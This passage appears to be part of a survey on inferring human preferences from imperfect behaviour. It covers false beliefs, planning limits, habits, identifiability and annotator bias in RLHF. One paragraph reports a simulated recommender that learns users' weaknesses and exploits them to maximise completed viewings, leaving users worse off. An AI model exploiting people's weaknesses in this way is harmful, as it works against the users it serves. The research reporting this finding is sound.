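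The model also depends on a judgment about which preference counts. It treats the undiscounted rewards as what the person wants, which favours the lunch they planned over the doughnut they want when standing outside the shop. That seems right for a smoker who wants to quit, but less obviously right for someone who enjoys changing their mind. Choices alone don't show whether a machine should serve the earlier plan or the later desire.

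### Wrong ideas about how the world works

A person can also plan well using a wrong picture of what their actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, take this picture as the hidden variable. They call it the internal dynamics model. It gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the person assigns to reaching situation s′ after taking action a in situation s. The person's choices follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, but the value Q(s, a) of each action comes from T and not from the real world:

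Q(s, a) = the average, over the outcomes s′ that T predicts, of R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)

V(s) = log of the sum of exp(Q(s, b)) over all actions b

Here R is the reward, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. Standard inverse reinforcement learning uses the same formulas but assumes that T is correct.

If both the goal and T are unknown, it can be impossible to infer either from the person's choices. Suppose a person operates a robot arm that can fetch the left or right of two cups. The right-hand lever moves the arm right, but the person is sitting opposite the robot and may think it moves the arm left. To them, the lever they think leads to the cup they want is worth 1 more than the other. If they press the right-hand lever, the probability that they want the right cup is 0.73 if they understand the levers and 0.27 if they have them reversed.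 For a machine that treats the two beliefs as equally likely, the probability is 0.5, however many times the person presses that lever.

A calibration task, in which the machine already knows the goal, helps it separate what the person wants from what they believe. Suppose someone asks the person to fetch the left cup on three occasions, and they press the right lever each time. The probability that they have the levers mixed up rises to 0.95. If they then press the right lever when their goal is unknown, the machine can assign a probability of 0.71 to their wanting the left cup.

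Reddy and colleagues therefore learn T from tasks with known rewards before inferring unknown rewards. The program searches for the T that makes the person's recorded actions most probable, subject to the equations above. It needs several tasks with different targets, because with only one, a T in which every action leads straight to the target would explain anything the person did. The program can also assume that the person expects only outcomes that some real action could produce, which helps when their beliefs are not too far from the truth.

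In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of users with false beliefs. It recovered them accurately when given the transition model T learned from known tasks. A rival method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the method using the learned T.

Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the known tasks. Players crashed often, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and the T that best explained their actions had a slower game speed than the real game. The program then assisted players by working out, at each moment, where they expected their chosen thruster to take the craft, and carrying out the action whose real result would be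 closest to that. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

These results show that the assistance worked, but they are weaker evidence that the program inferred the players' beliefs correctly, since nobody can observe those beliefs directly. The assistance also made the craft fly 30% slower on average, and a slower craft might be easier to land whatever the player believes about gravity. The program fitted only a few physical settings and treated them as constant, so it would not suit people who are still learning the controls. Rewards were inferred only in simulation, not in the tests of landing assistance.

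Later evidence confirms that misconceptions affect the feedback people give machines. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 211 participants. The researchers first taught participants how a grid world worked, then changed that understanding with written instructions. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate cause, indicated that participants' internal models helped determine their feedback. The effect appeared in comparisons, path corrections and uses of an off switch.

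So the recipe from the previous section, which scores a signal by the behaviour it stands for, has to score that behaviour by what the person thinks it will lead to. If someone steers a robot away from a bridge because they wrongly believe it is weak, a machine that assumes they know the bridge is sound will infer that they dislike bridges. It will then avoid sound bridges elsewhere, including ones the person would happily use.

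### Wrong ideas about what the AI can do

Feedback on a machine also depends on what the person expects the machine to do next. Suppose the robot with the coffee mug has already planned to go around the laptop, and the person presses stop. If they knew the plan, they probably want no delivery at all, with posteriors of 0.71 for no delivery, 0.20 for a careful one and 0.09 for a quick one. If they thought the arm was about to pass over the laptop, the earlier result holds, with a posterior of 0.47 for a careful delivery. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling such beliefs explicitly, because people who evaluate AI systems on complex tasks may misjudge what the systems are doing.

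A related mistake is misjudging how capable a system will be after training. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study how this mistake affects people's comparisons. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method described earlier of training on such comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, a labeller compares a clip of a self-driving car taking a short road along a cliff with a clip of it taking a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one.

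Researchers have usually assumed that the labeller adds up the rewards visible in each clip, or that the labeller judges each action by how good it would be for an AI that acts optimally from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal AI with the one the labeller imagines:

P(x preferred to y) = exp(β × A(x)) ÷ (exp(β × A(x)) + exp(β × A(y)))

The hidden variable is an imagined AI. A(x) is the discounted sum of the advantages of the actions in clip x. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the imagined AI's usual behaviour in the same situation, counting everything the imagined AI would do afterwards.

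Suppose the cliff road is worth 1 if the car drives it well and −1 if it doesn't, and the inland road is worth 0. A car that drives well with probability p gets an average of 2p − 1 from the cliff road. A labeller who believes p is 0.9 values the cliff road at 0.8 and will tend to prefer it. If p is really 0.3, the cliff road is worth −0.4, and a car trained on that preference would do better on the inland road.

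Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let δ be the gap between the value the labeller assigns to one action and the value they would assign under the ideal belief, the one whose preferences lead to the best policy that training can reach. Then

total reward ≥ best achievable reward − δ ÷ (1 − γ)

A mistake of size δ can make an action look best only if that action is worse than the best one by less than δ. The AI then loses less than δ each time it reaches that situation. The discounted number of visits is at most 1 ÷ (1 − γ), so the total discounted loss is less than δ ÷ (1 − γ). If the labeller is wrong about several actions, the largest gap replaces δ in this bound.

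The guarantee is fairly weak in practice. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, it allows a loss of up to 5 out of a maximum total of 10 for an AI that earns between 0 and 1 at every step. The proof also assumes noiseless comparisons of single actions and a system that stores a separate choice for every situation. Dandekar and colleagues give a version for noisy comparisons but none for neural networks, where changing the choice in one situation can alter behaviour in others.

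They tested the idea in a small grid world with two cliffs, where an AI took random actions some of the time. Simulated labellers compared paths while assuming some level of randomness, which might be wrong. The average rewards after training were:

| Share of the AI's actions that are random | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller assumes no random actions | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
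| Labeller assumes the true share | 7.92 | 1.47 | −3.70 | −7.36 |

Labellers who assumed that a clumsy AI was perfect taught it to walk too close to the cliffs. At a share of 0.1, however, the AI did better when labellers overestimated it. At 0.3, accurate beliefs had only a small advantage, and the error intervals overlapped. Accurate beliefs about the AI are therefore a reasonable default for labellers, but they don't always give the best result.

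In their study with people, some participants first watched a simulated car drive safely, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither video. All then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving. One clip in each pair was faster and would be dangerous if the car copied it badly. The analysis used 46 people in each group. Those who had seen the crash preferred the safer clips more than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash gives the safer answers about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw neither video.

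Watching a crash might make people more cautious about driving in general, without changing what they believe about this car. Participants' written comments on the car's skills were more negative after the crash video, which supports the belief explanation but doesn't rule out general caution. The study also tested only whether beliefs affect preferences, and did not compare how well the formula and its alternatives predict people's answers.

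With this kind of error, correcting the belief may be easier than modelling it. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing labellers how the current system behaves before they compare anything. They warn that the examples must be representative, since a flattering selection would manipulate the answers. *RLHS* (2026) describes a similar remedy for AI advisers, in which evaluators rate advice after seeing a plausible simulation of its results, such as how a purchase turns out. In tests on shopping, restaurant and course recommendations, systems trained this way were better aligned with users than those trained with ordinary feedback.

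### Plans that stop too early

Some people know what they want and how the world works but cannot think far enough ahead to get it. The Boltzmann rule does not represent this limit, because its probabilities depend on how good an option is, not on how hard it is to find. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrate the problem with two mazes. In one, a person chooses an orange star over a blue star. In the other, the orange star is just as far away but harder to find, and the person goes to the blue star. The rewards and the lengths of the best paths are the same in both mazes, so the Boltzmann rule cannot explain the difference.

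Jacob and colleagues add a hidden budget b, the amount of computation that the person does before acting:

P(action | reward) = the sum over b of P(b) × P(action | reward, b)

P(action | reward, b) comes from running a planning program and stopping it after b steps. The calculation stays manageable if the program has a usable answer after each step, as many search programs do, because one run to the largest b also gives the probabilities for every smaller b.

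A reward beyond the reach of a person's planning doesn't influence their choices, just as the packet of peanuts didn't influence the shopper who never noticed it. But a machine can learn a person's planning budget by comparing their choices in easy and hard mazes. It could then offer useful help, such as giving a hint at the first turning and leaving the rest to the person.

In a test with simulated people who searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, the budget model recovered the budgets almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The comparison favours the budget model because Jacob and colleagues generated the data with it.

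Fitting budgets made little difference to predictions about real people. Jacob and colleagues used data from 948 games in which a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. The model had to infer the speaker's target from the description. With separate budgets for players of different skill, it was right 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for a Boltzmann model. With separate budgets for easy, medium and hard rounds, it was right 82.7% of the time, against 83.5% for the Boltzmann model. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves, and a model that adjusted a different setting of the same search program predicted about 43.8%.

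The budgets themselves were more informative. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to choose words by their literal meaning, while stronger players sometimes considered how a listener would interpret them. These patterns suggest that the budget measures something real about planning, but they don't show that it helps to infer people's values, since everyone in the chess data shared the goal of winning.

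### Errors that stay with a person

People also repeatedly make the same mistake for reasons nobody has identified. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who can walk to work by several routes. Route B is the best, but they have taken route A on each of the last four days. The Boltzmann rule still predicts route B for the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others.

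Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single choices:

P(policy) is proportional to exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The hidden variable is the person's policy, meaning their entire way of behaving. Good policies start with a higher probability, and each action the person takes raises the probability of the policies that would have produced it.

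In a simplified example, a person has a habit of taking either route A or route B, and follows it nine days in ten. The habit of taking the better route has a prior probability of 0.73. If B is better, the machine first predicts A with probability 0.32. This rises to 0.71 after seeing A once, and to 0.90 after seeing A four days in a row. A machine that applied the Boltzmann rule to each day separately, with B worth 1 more than A and β = 1, would predict A with probability 0.27 every day.

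Habits also change how much the choices reveal about goals. Suppose the machine starts with a probability of 0.5 that each route is better for this person. If it treats four days on route A as independent choices, the probability that A is better rises to 98%. If it allows for the habit, the probability rises to only 73%, the same as after a single independent choice. Watching the same commute for another month would add almost nothing. The machine would learn more from a new situation, such as the person's first walk to a different office.

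The set of all possible policies is too large to list. Laidlaw and Dragan use a neural network that takes a situation and a list of random numbers and returns the probability of each action. Each list of numbers corresponds to one policy. They train the network so that its policies earn high rewards but differ as much as possible. When someone begins to act, a second program uses their past actions to predict the next one. The method needs no human data in advance, but the modeller must know the reward function and be able to simulate the environment.

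They tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than chance. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate human players, although it was given less than three minutes of each person's play. Artificial partners trained with the policy model also scored higher with a simulated human than those trained with the Boltzmann model. Surprisingly, partners that could remember the human's earlier actions performed about as well as partners that couldn't.

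In all these tests, the machine was given the players' goal. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better inferences about goals, but they leave that to future work. A model that predicts players' actions no better than chance when their goal is known is certainly a poor basis for inferring an unknown one. But a better predictor might still infer goals incorrectly, because a flexible distribution over policies might explain a real preference as a habit.

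### Choosing among the models

The choice of model depends on when the suspected error occurs. If it disappears when someone explains the facts, the person had a false belief. If it appears only when a temptation is close, the modeller should include discounting. If it becomes more common as the problem gets harder to search, that suggests a planning limit. If the person repeats the error and none of these changes affects it, the modeller can represent it with a distribution over policies, without specifying a cause.

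Each variable also needs data in which the error and the preference would lead to different behaviour:

| Extra hidden variable | Data that separates it from preference |
|---|---|
| Steepness of discounting, and whether the person foresees it | The same options at short and long delays |
| Beliefs about the facts | Choices before and after the person learns the truth |
| Beliefs about what actions do | Several tasks with known goals |
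| Beliefs about the AI | Comparisons made before and after seeing how the AI behaves |
| Planning budget | Easy and hard searches for the same rewards |
| Whole policy | A few minutes of behaviour, if the reward is known, and varied situations if it isn't |

The amount of data used varies widely. Jacob and colleagues used about 75,000 chess moves to fit budgets for groups of players, after training the underlying chess model on roughly 6 million. Reddy and colleagues used nine landing sites, but each player had to attempt them without help before the program could assist.

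Adding several variables at once makes inference harder. If the reward, β, the steepness of discounting and the person's belief can each take ten values, there are 10,000 combinations to evaluate, compared with 100 for the reward and β alone. The bigger problem is that many of those combinations may explain the data equally well. It therefore makes sense to add one variable at a time, starting with an error that the modeller has independent reason to expect. Researchers can also try to learn the form of the bias from data, but that makes the model even more flexible.

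Predictive accuracy is not always enough to show which variable belongs in a model. In the colour game, the budget model and the Boltzmann model were almost equally accurate but gave different accounts of the players. A machine that acts on the wrong account might offer an explanation to someone who needed more time, or withhold a doughnut from someone who likes doughnuts. A machine can more easily dismiss choices that people meant if its model readily attributes choices to bias.

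An error variable does not help if the person had no preference. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF Is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish genuine preferences from answers given without an opinion, preferences formed only because someone asked, and effects of how the question was asked. They argue that developers should test for these before training on the answers. A simple test is to ask some questions twice, with different wording or with the options in reverse order. If the answers change, the machine should treat them as weak evidence of a goal.

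## Checking whether behaviour could settle what the person wants

A designer can work out before collecting any data whether the planned observations could reveal what the person wants. A goal is identifiable from a certain kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. If each possible observation has the same probability under two goals, Bayes' rule leaves their relative odds at the prior value, however much data the machine collects. Rawat and Rust count identifiability among the basic problems that economics and machine learning share.

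Some of these ambiguities are harmless, since the machine would do the same thing under either goal. Others could lead it to do the opposite of what the person wants.

### Ambiguities that do little harm

Adding the same amount to the reward of every option does not change behaviour, because the Boltzmann rule depends only on differences in reward. Someone who values tea at 3 and coffee at 2 chooses exactly like someone who values them at 103 and 102, and a machine should bring both people tea. In tasks with several steps, adding the same amount to every step can change behaviour if routes differ in length. If every step gains 1, a five-step route gains 2 more than a three-step route, and at β = 1 its odds relative to the shorter route rise by a factor of 7.4, so behaviour can distinguish the two reward functions.

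A less obvious case is potential shaping. It adds the following amount to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation. With γ = 1, the Φ values for the situations along the way cancel, leaving only the value at the end minus the value at the start. If Φ is 0 at the end of every path, the totals for all paths from the same start change by the same amount.

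For example, a person stands in a hallway with two doors. The left door leads to a kitchen, where they will have coffee, and the right door leads to a study, where they will read. In the second column below, Φ is 3 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left door | 0 | 3 |
| Have coffee | 2 | −1 |
| Take the right door | 0 | 0 |
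| Read | 1 | 1 |

Under both reward functions, coffee is worth 2 in total and reading is worth 1, so at β = 1 the person goes left with probability 0.73.

Now suppose builders swap the two rooms. Under the original rewards, the person should go right, for coffee. A machine that had learned the shaped rewards would assign a value of 4 to taking the left door and reading, and −1 to taking the right door and having coffee, so it would send the person to the study. The ambiguity was harmless before the swap but now leads to a mistake. The person's behaviour after the swap can also resolve it. The person now goes right with probability 0.73 under the original rewards and 0.007 under the shaped ones, so seeing them go right once would raise the probability of the original rewards from 0.5 to 0.99.

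*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose such environments. Demonstrations in a single environment cannot reveal shaping, or the rewards of situations that nobody can reach in it. The paper cites earlier proofs that demonstrations in as few as two environments can be enough, if they differ in the right ways. In its experiments, choosing the most informative environments produced rewards as good as those from rival methods, with up to five times fewer demonstrations. The main analysis assumes that the machine already knows β and which features of a situation matter.

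Badly chosen options can leave a similar gap even in single choices. Suppose a meal's reward is a × taste − b × price, and on every menu an extra pound buys exactly one extra point of taste. Each extra pound then changes the reward by a − b, so choices reveal only that difference. A person with a = 3 and b = 2 orders the same meals as one with a = 2 and b = 1. Offering two dishes at the same price, one a point tastier, would tell them apart. At β = 1, the first person picks the tastier dish 95% of the time and the second 88%.

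### Strong preferences or reliable choices

Since doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward, choices reveal only the product of β and the differences in reward.

For one person choosing among fixed options, this usually doesn't matter, because β does not affect which option is best. It matters when the machine compares that person's reward with something else. Suppose Ann and Ben share an office. Ann picks 22 degrees over 18 in 88% of cases, and Ben picks 18 in 73%. The product of β and the gap in reward is 2 for Ann and 1 for Ben. If both have a β of 1, Ann cares twice as much as Ben, and a machine that adds up their rewards should choose 22 degrees. If Ann's β is 4 and Ben's is still 1, her gap is only 0.5 and the machine should choose 18. Observing more choices between the same two temperatures will never reveal which values of β are correct. The same problem arises when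 a machine has to decide whether to interrupt someone to get a better guess about their preference.

An option with a known value can fix the unit. The machine might offer Ann a choice between 22 degrees and 18 degrees plus some money, and raise the amount until she picks each option half the time. The two options are then equally good for her whatever her β is, so the amount measures in pounds how much more she values 22 degrees than 18. How sharply her choices change around that amount gives β. This doesn't entirely settle the dispute with Ben, since a pound may be worth more to one of them than to the other.

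The product also stays the same if both signs change. A β of 2 with a gap of 1 predicts the same choices as a β of −2 with a gap of −1. A negative β describes someone who reliably picks what is worse for them. Researchers normally exclude this by requiring β to be at least 0. That is a sensible assumption about people, but the choices cannot confirm it.

### One way of behaving, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how far this problem extends when the machine assumes nothing about the person's rationality. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns R into behaviour. A pair fits the person if

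p(R) = π

where π is the person's policy. They let the machine know π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that have not come up, so it has nothing left to learn by watching.

Even then, every reward function fits. For any R, there is a planner that produces π from it, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and its consequences depend on which pair the machine adopts. Consider a commuter who walks on dry days and takes the bus on wet ones. Three of the pairs that fit are:

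| Planner | Reward for walking when dry or taking the bus when wet | Reward for the other choices | How the planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 | 0 | Highest immediate reward |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Lowest immediate reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Walks when dry and takes the bus when wet, whatever the rewards |

All three explanations predict every journey correctly. A machine acting on the first would help the commuter do what they already do. One acting on the second would try to get them to take the bus in fine weather and walk in the rain. One acting on the third would have no reason to help. Probably none of the three is right. The commuter might, for instance, want more exercise and regret taking the bus so often when it rains.

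When a person's beliefs are also unknown, the opposite goal can seem quite a natural explanation of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house and Bob can beat her only with one particular pair of cards. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and think, from the odds, that he is unlikely to have those cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and infer from his confidence that he has them. Her rewards in the two cases are exact opposites. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, but only if the observer already assumes that she is pursuing some goal fairly sensibly.

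If a machine has not ruled out any reward function, it cannot be sure of avoiding a large loss by acting cautiously. Suppose its possible policies score between 0 and 10 under one reward function, and it chooses a policy that scores 6. Its loss, measured against the best policy, is 4. Under the opposite reward function, the scores run from −10 to 0 and the same policy scores −6, so the loss is 6. The two losses add up to 10 for any policy, so at least one of them is 5 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general form of this result, which says that whatever the machine does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

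### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Their argument that this does not help has three steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. A program for any fitting pair is therefore nearly a program for the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
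2. Each pair in the commuter table needs only the policy and a few extra instructions. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible length.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back also takes only a few instructions. So the person's true pair and its exact opposite have almost the same length.

A standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of length. A ten-bit difference makes the shorter pair about a thousand times more probable, so pairs of almost the same length can have very different probabilities. But the few bits that separate a pair from its opposite depend on the programming language and could favour either one, so they are not evidence of what the person wants.

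The proofs assume a language that can express these operations briefly. A language built to describe the true pair in one symbol would give a different answer, but designing it would require knowing the true pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much longer than the three in the table, which would make a simplicity prior favour the wrong ones. A realistic planner has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments of what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgments vary with the order of the questions. A correct description would have to include the outcome of such judgments, which the policy does not contain.

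This part of the argument is weaker than the proofs. Anyone who thinks the brain represents goals explicitly might expect a fairly short description of them once the data include brain activity as well as behaviour. But the result about opposites would hold even if the conjecture were false.

Some obvious repairs also fail. Counting the program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is always 0, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the rational pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it would allow a mixture in which the commuter is fully rational on dry days and indifferent on wet ones.

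### Restricting the planner

Researchers usually reply that the theorem is correct but that a machine doesn't have to consider every possible planner. A modeller can assume that β is positive, or that the person's only bias is hyperbolic discounting. Algorithms that learn biases from data make a looser assumption, such as that the planner is close to the Boltzmann rule. Limiting what rewards can depend on may also help. If only being dry, getting exercise and arriving on time can carry reward, then taking the bus can't be rewarding in itself.

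Tasks with known goals narrow down the possible planners more directly. Suppose someone offers the commuter £20 to take the bus on a dry day, and the machine assumes the commuter's goal is to earn the money. The rational planner takes the bus, the anti-rational one walks, and the indifferent one ignores the reward and also walks. If each planner departs from its rule one time in ten and each starts with a probability of one third, one bus ride raises the rational planner's probability to 0.82, and a second raises it to 0.98.

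The reply supports the main point, because it relies on somebody's assumption that the commuter wanted the £20. The machine did not observe that goal. The commuter might have taken the bus to please the person making the offer, or because they were tired. Adding a rule to take the bus whenever there is an offer of money would also make an indifferent planner fit again. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, call assumptions like the one about the £20 "normative assumptions" and compare them to the labels that a learning program needs before it can sort anything. One of their examples is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that being angry is not good for that person.

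The machine must also assume that the planner it learned from one task still describes the person in the next. People who choose sensibly between sums of money may choose differently when one option is a cigarette. A task with a known goal is therefore more convincing when it resembles the one where the goal is unknown, with similar temptations and time pressure.

These concessions are tolerable for most practical purposes. People infer one another's goals all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. A machine can use the same assumptions, provided its designers state them so that others can object.

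Learning the planner also carries a risk, because a system that has learned someone's weaknesses can exploit them. In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, a system recommended videos to 150 artificial users. When it had accurate information about both their preferences and their weaknesses, and chose videos to maximise completed viewings, users finished about 77% of the videos, at an average value to them of −2.4, where 0 is the value of doing something else instead. When a system picked the video each user would most prefer, users finished 46%, at an average value of about 3. The gap is partly due to the simulation's assumption that weaknesses make people watch but add nothing to their enjoyment.

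### A bias that looks like a different world

The planner is not the only thing that can hide a person's goal. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider someone who chooses sensibly but misperceives the results. The person repeatedly picks one of several options, and each option succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability μ. They see a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. To them, the option appears to succeed with probability

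perceived mean = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose a technician is testing two pumps, which work 80% and 40% of the time, but reads the indicator light the wrong way round, so u = 0 and v = 1. The pumps appear to work 20% and 60% of the time, and the technician comes to rely on the second pump, which is the worse one. Another technician, who reads the light correctly, has two pumps that actually work 20% and 60% of the time and also comes to rely on the second.

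Biechy and colleagues prove that nobody can tell these two people apart from their choices alone. They assume that both start with the same beliefs and choose by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and taking the option with the highest draw. Their first choices therefore have the same probabilities. They are then equally likely to see a success, so their updated beliefs and the probabilities of their next choices are also the same, and the argument repeats at every step. An observer who starts by giving the bias a probability of 0.5 will still give it 0.5 after any number of choices.

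In simulations, several statistical methods identified the biased users with an accuracy of 0.500, no better than a coin toss. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, did no better when it read records of the choices.

How much harm this causes depends on u and v. The formula equals v + (u − v)μ, so the perceived order of the options is correct whenever u is greater than v. In one simulation, u was 0.75 and v was 0.15, and options worth 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.35 appeared to be worth 0.27, 0.45, 0.51 and 0.36. The gaps shrink but the order stays the same, so a machine that only has to rank these options can ignore the bias. The ranking reverses only when v is greater than u, as it is for the first technician.

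The proof also assumes that the observer sees neither the real results nor the perceived ones. A machine that could check whether the pumps worked would soon detect that the first technician preferred the worse pump. A designer may find it easier to measure the environment independently than to work out the person's bias from their choices.

### Exposing confirmation bias by intervening

Biechy and colleagues get a more encouraging result for confirmation bias, in which a person discounts evidence against what they already believe. In their model, the person always notices successes, but the more confident they are in an option, the less likely they are to register its failures. If a mediocre option succeeds early on, they can get stuck with it because they see its later failures as successes. In one simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones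 after 1,000 rounds.

The dependence on belief makes the bias detectable. The observer makes one option fail several times in a row and sees whether the person abandons it. Suppose the person starts out as confident in the option as if they had seen five successes and one failure, so they expect it to succeed with probability 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased person has counted five successes and 17 failures, and expects success with probability 0.23. A person who saw every failure as a success has counted 21 successes and one failure, and expects success with probability 0.95. The person's next choice is then strong evidence of whether they have the bias.

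Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of failures makes the error as small as the observer likes, if the person is confident enough at the start and the bias is strong enough. Their formula guarantees an error of at most 10% after 260 forced rounds. In the simulation, about 16 forced rounds were enough to identify users with 95% accuracy. When the observer let users choose freely and made the option fail only when they picked it, the test took 27 rounds, but unbiased users had only about 10 forced failures.

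These figures come from an extreme case. With the settings used, a simulated person with that starting confidence would register roughly one failure in 3,600. The forced test still worked for some weaker biases, but the free-choice version did not reach the target within 600 rounds for one of them.

The test does not work for every kind of misperception. Biechy and colleagues prove that forced failures reveal nothing about a fixed bias with v = 0, because biased and unbiased people both see every forced failure as a failure. The technician with the reversed light has v = 1 and would see forced failures as successes, so the proof does not apply and the two technicians' choices should eventually differ. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would be sufficient for fixed biases with v above 0, and whether choices alone could ever reveal confirmation bias.

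None of this evidence comes from human users. The model allows only two explanations for staying with a failing option, but real people have others. Someone may go back to a café after three bad meals because they like the owner, and the test would classify that preference as a bias. The method also requires either deceiving people or spoiling their results. Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 forced failures would be far too disruptive, and that fabricated outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Showing consenting people true evidence that contradicts their belief would be more acceptable.

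### What can be learned from someone who is still learning

People are often still finding out what they like while a machine watches them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what such a person's choices can reveal. They first assume only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average reward the person loses per choice by not always taking the best option shrinks towards zero.

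For such a person, a very simple rule finds a good option. The machine guesses that whatever the person chose last time is the best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

total reward lost by acting on the guesses ≤ 1 + total reward lost by the person

The machine copies each choice one step late, so it repeats the person's losses and adds at most 1 for its first guess. If the person has lost at most 10 after 100 choices, the machine loses at most 0.11 per choice. If the person has lost at most 100 after 10,000 choices, the machine loses at most about 0.01 per choice.

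The rest of the person's preferences may stay hidden forever. Someone who orders the same dish every night loses nothing by it if the dish is their favourite or if they like every dish equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a pair of cases like this to prove that no method can recover the full rewards of every no-regret learner. If the restaurant stops serving the dish, the machine has no basis for suggesting another.

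The second kind of learner they study follows the Boltzmann rule, using estimates of the rewards that gradually become accurate. This person continues to choose the worse options now and then, and the better ones among them more often. The machine can therefore recover a reward for every option from how often the person chooses it:

reward of an option = (log of its frequency − average log frequency over all options) ÷ β

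If someone has tea 70% of the time, coffee 20% and water 10%, this gives rewards of 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88 at β = 1, and half of each at β = 2. Choosing between these answers requires a value for β. The constant is set by convention, here by making the rewards add up to 0.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of these estimates shrinks as the choices accumulate, so the person's early mistakes gradually matter less. The proof requires the person to have tried every option at least once, and the bound on the error is much looser when they rarely choose some options. Two further guarantees for this kind of learner remain conjectures.

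So a person who makes graded mistakes reveals more than one who has settled on the best option. Both results also assume that the person learns from the true rewards. The technician who misreads the light keeps losing reward, so the guarantee for no-regret learners doesn't apply. A machine that copied the technician's last choice would pick the worse pump.

### Biases that annotators share

Comparing several people can reveal a bias that one person's choices cannot, but only partly. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, study the annotators whose comparisons developers use to train language models. Some annotators may favour an attribute such as length regardless of quality. Ferrara and colleagues give annotator k a bias θ_k, which adds to the reward that this annotator sees in a longer answer. When annotator k compares a longer answer with a shorter one,

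log odds of choosing the longer answer = real difference in quality + θ_k

Suppose one annotator chooses the longer answer 88% of the time and another chooses it half the time. Their log odds are 2 and 0, and all of these explanations fit perfectly:

| Real advantage of the longer answer | First annotator's bias | Second annotator's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |

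In every row, the first annotator's bias exceeds the second's by 2. But the longer answer might be no better, with the first annotator favouring length, or much better, with the second annotator disliking length. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in general, the comparisons determine the differences between annotators' biases but not their average. Raising every bias by some amount and lowering the reward for the attribute by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged.

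Even the differences between annotators can be estimated only if their work overlaps. Two annotators are linked if they both judged the same pair and only one answer in it had the attribute. A chain of such links has to connect everyone. If two teams never share such a pair, each team has its own unknown average, and people in different teams can't be compared. An annotator who always picks the longer answer has no finite estimate.

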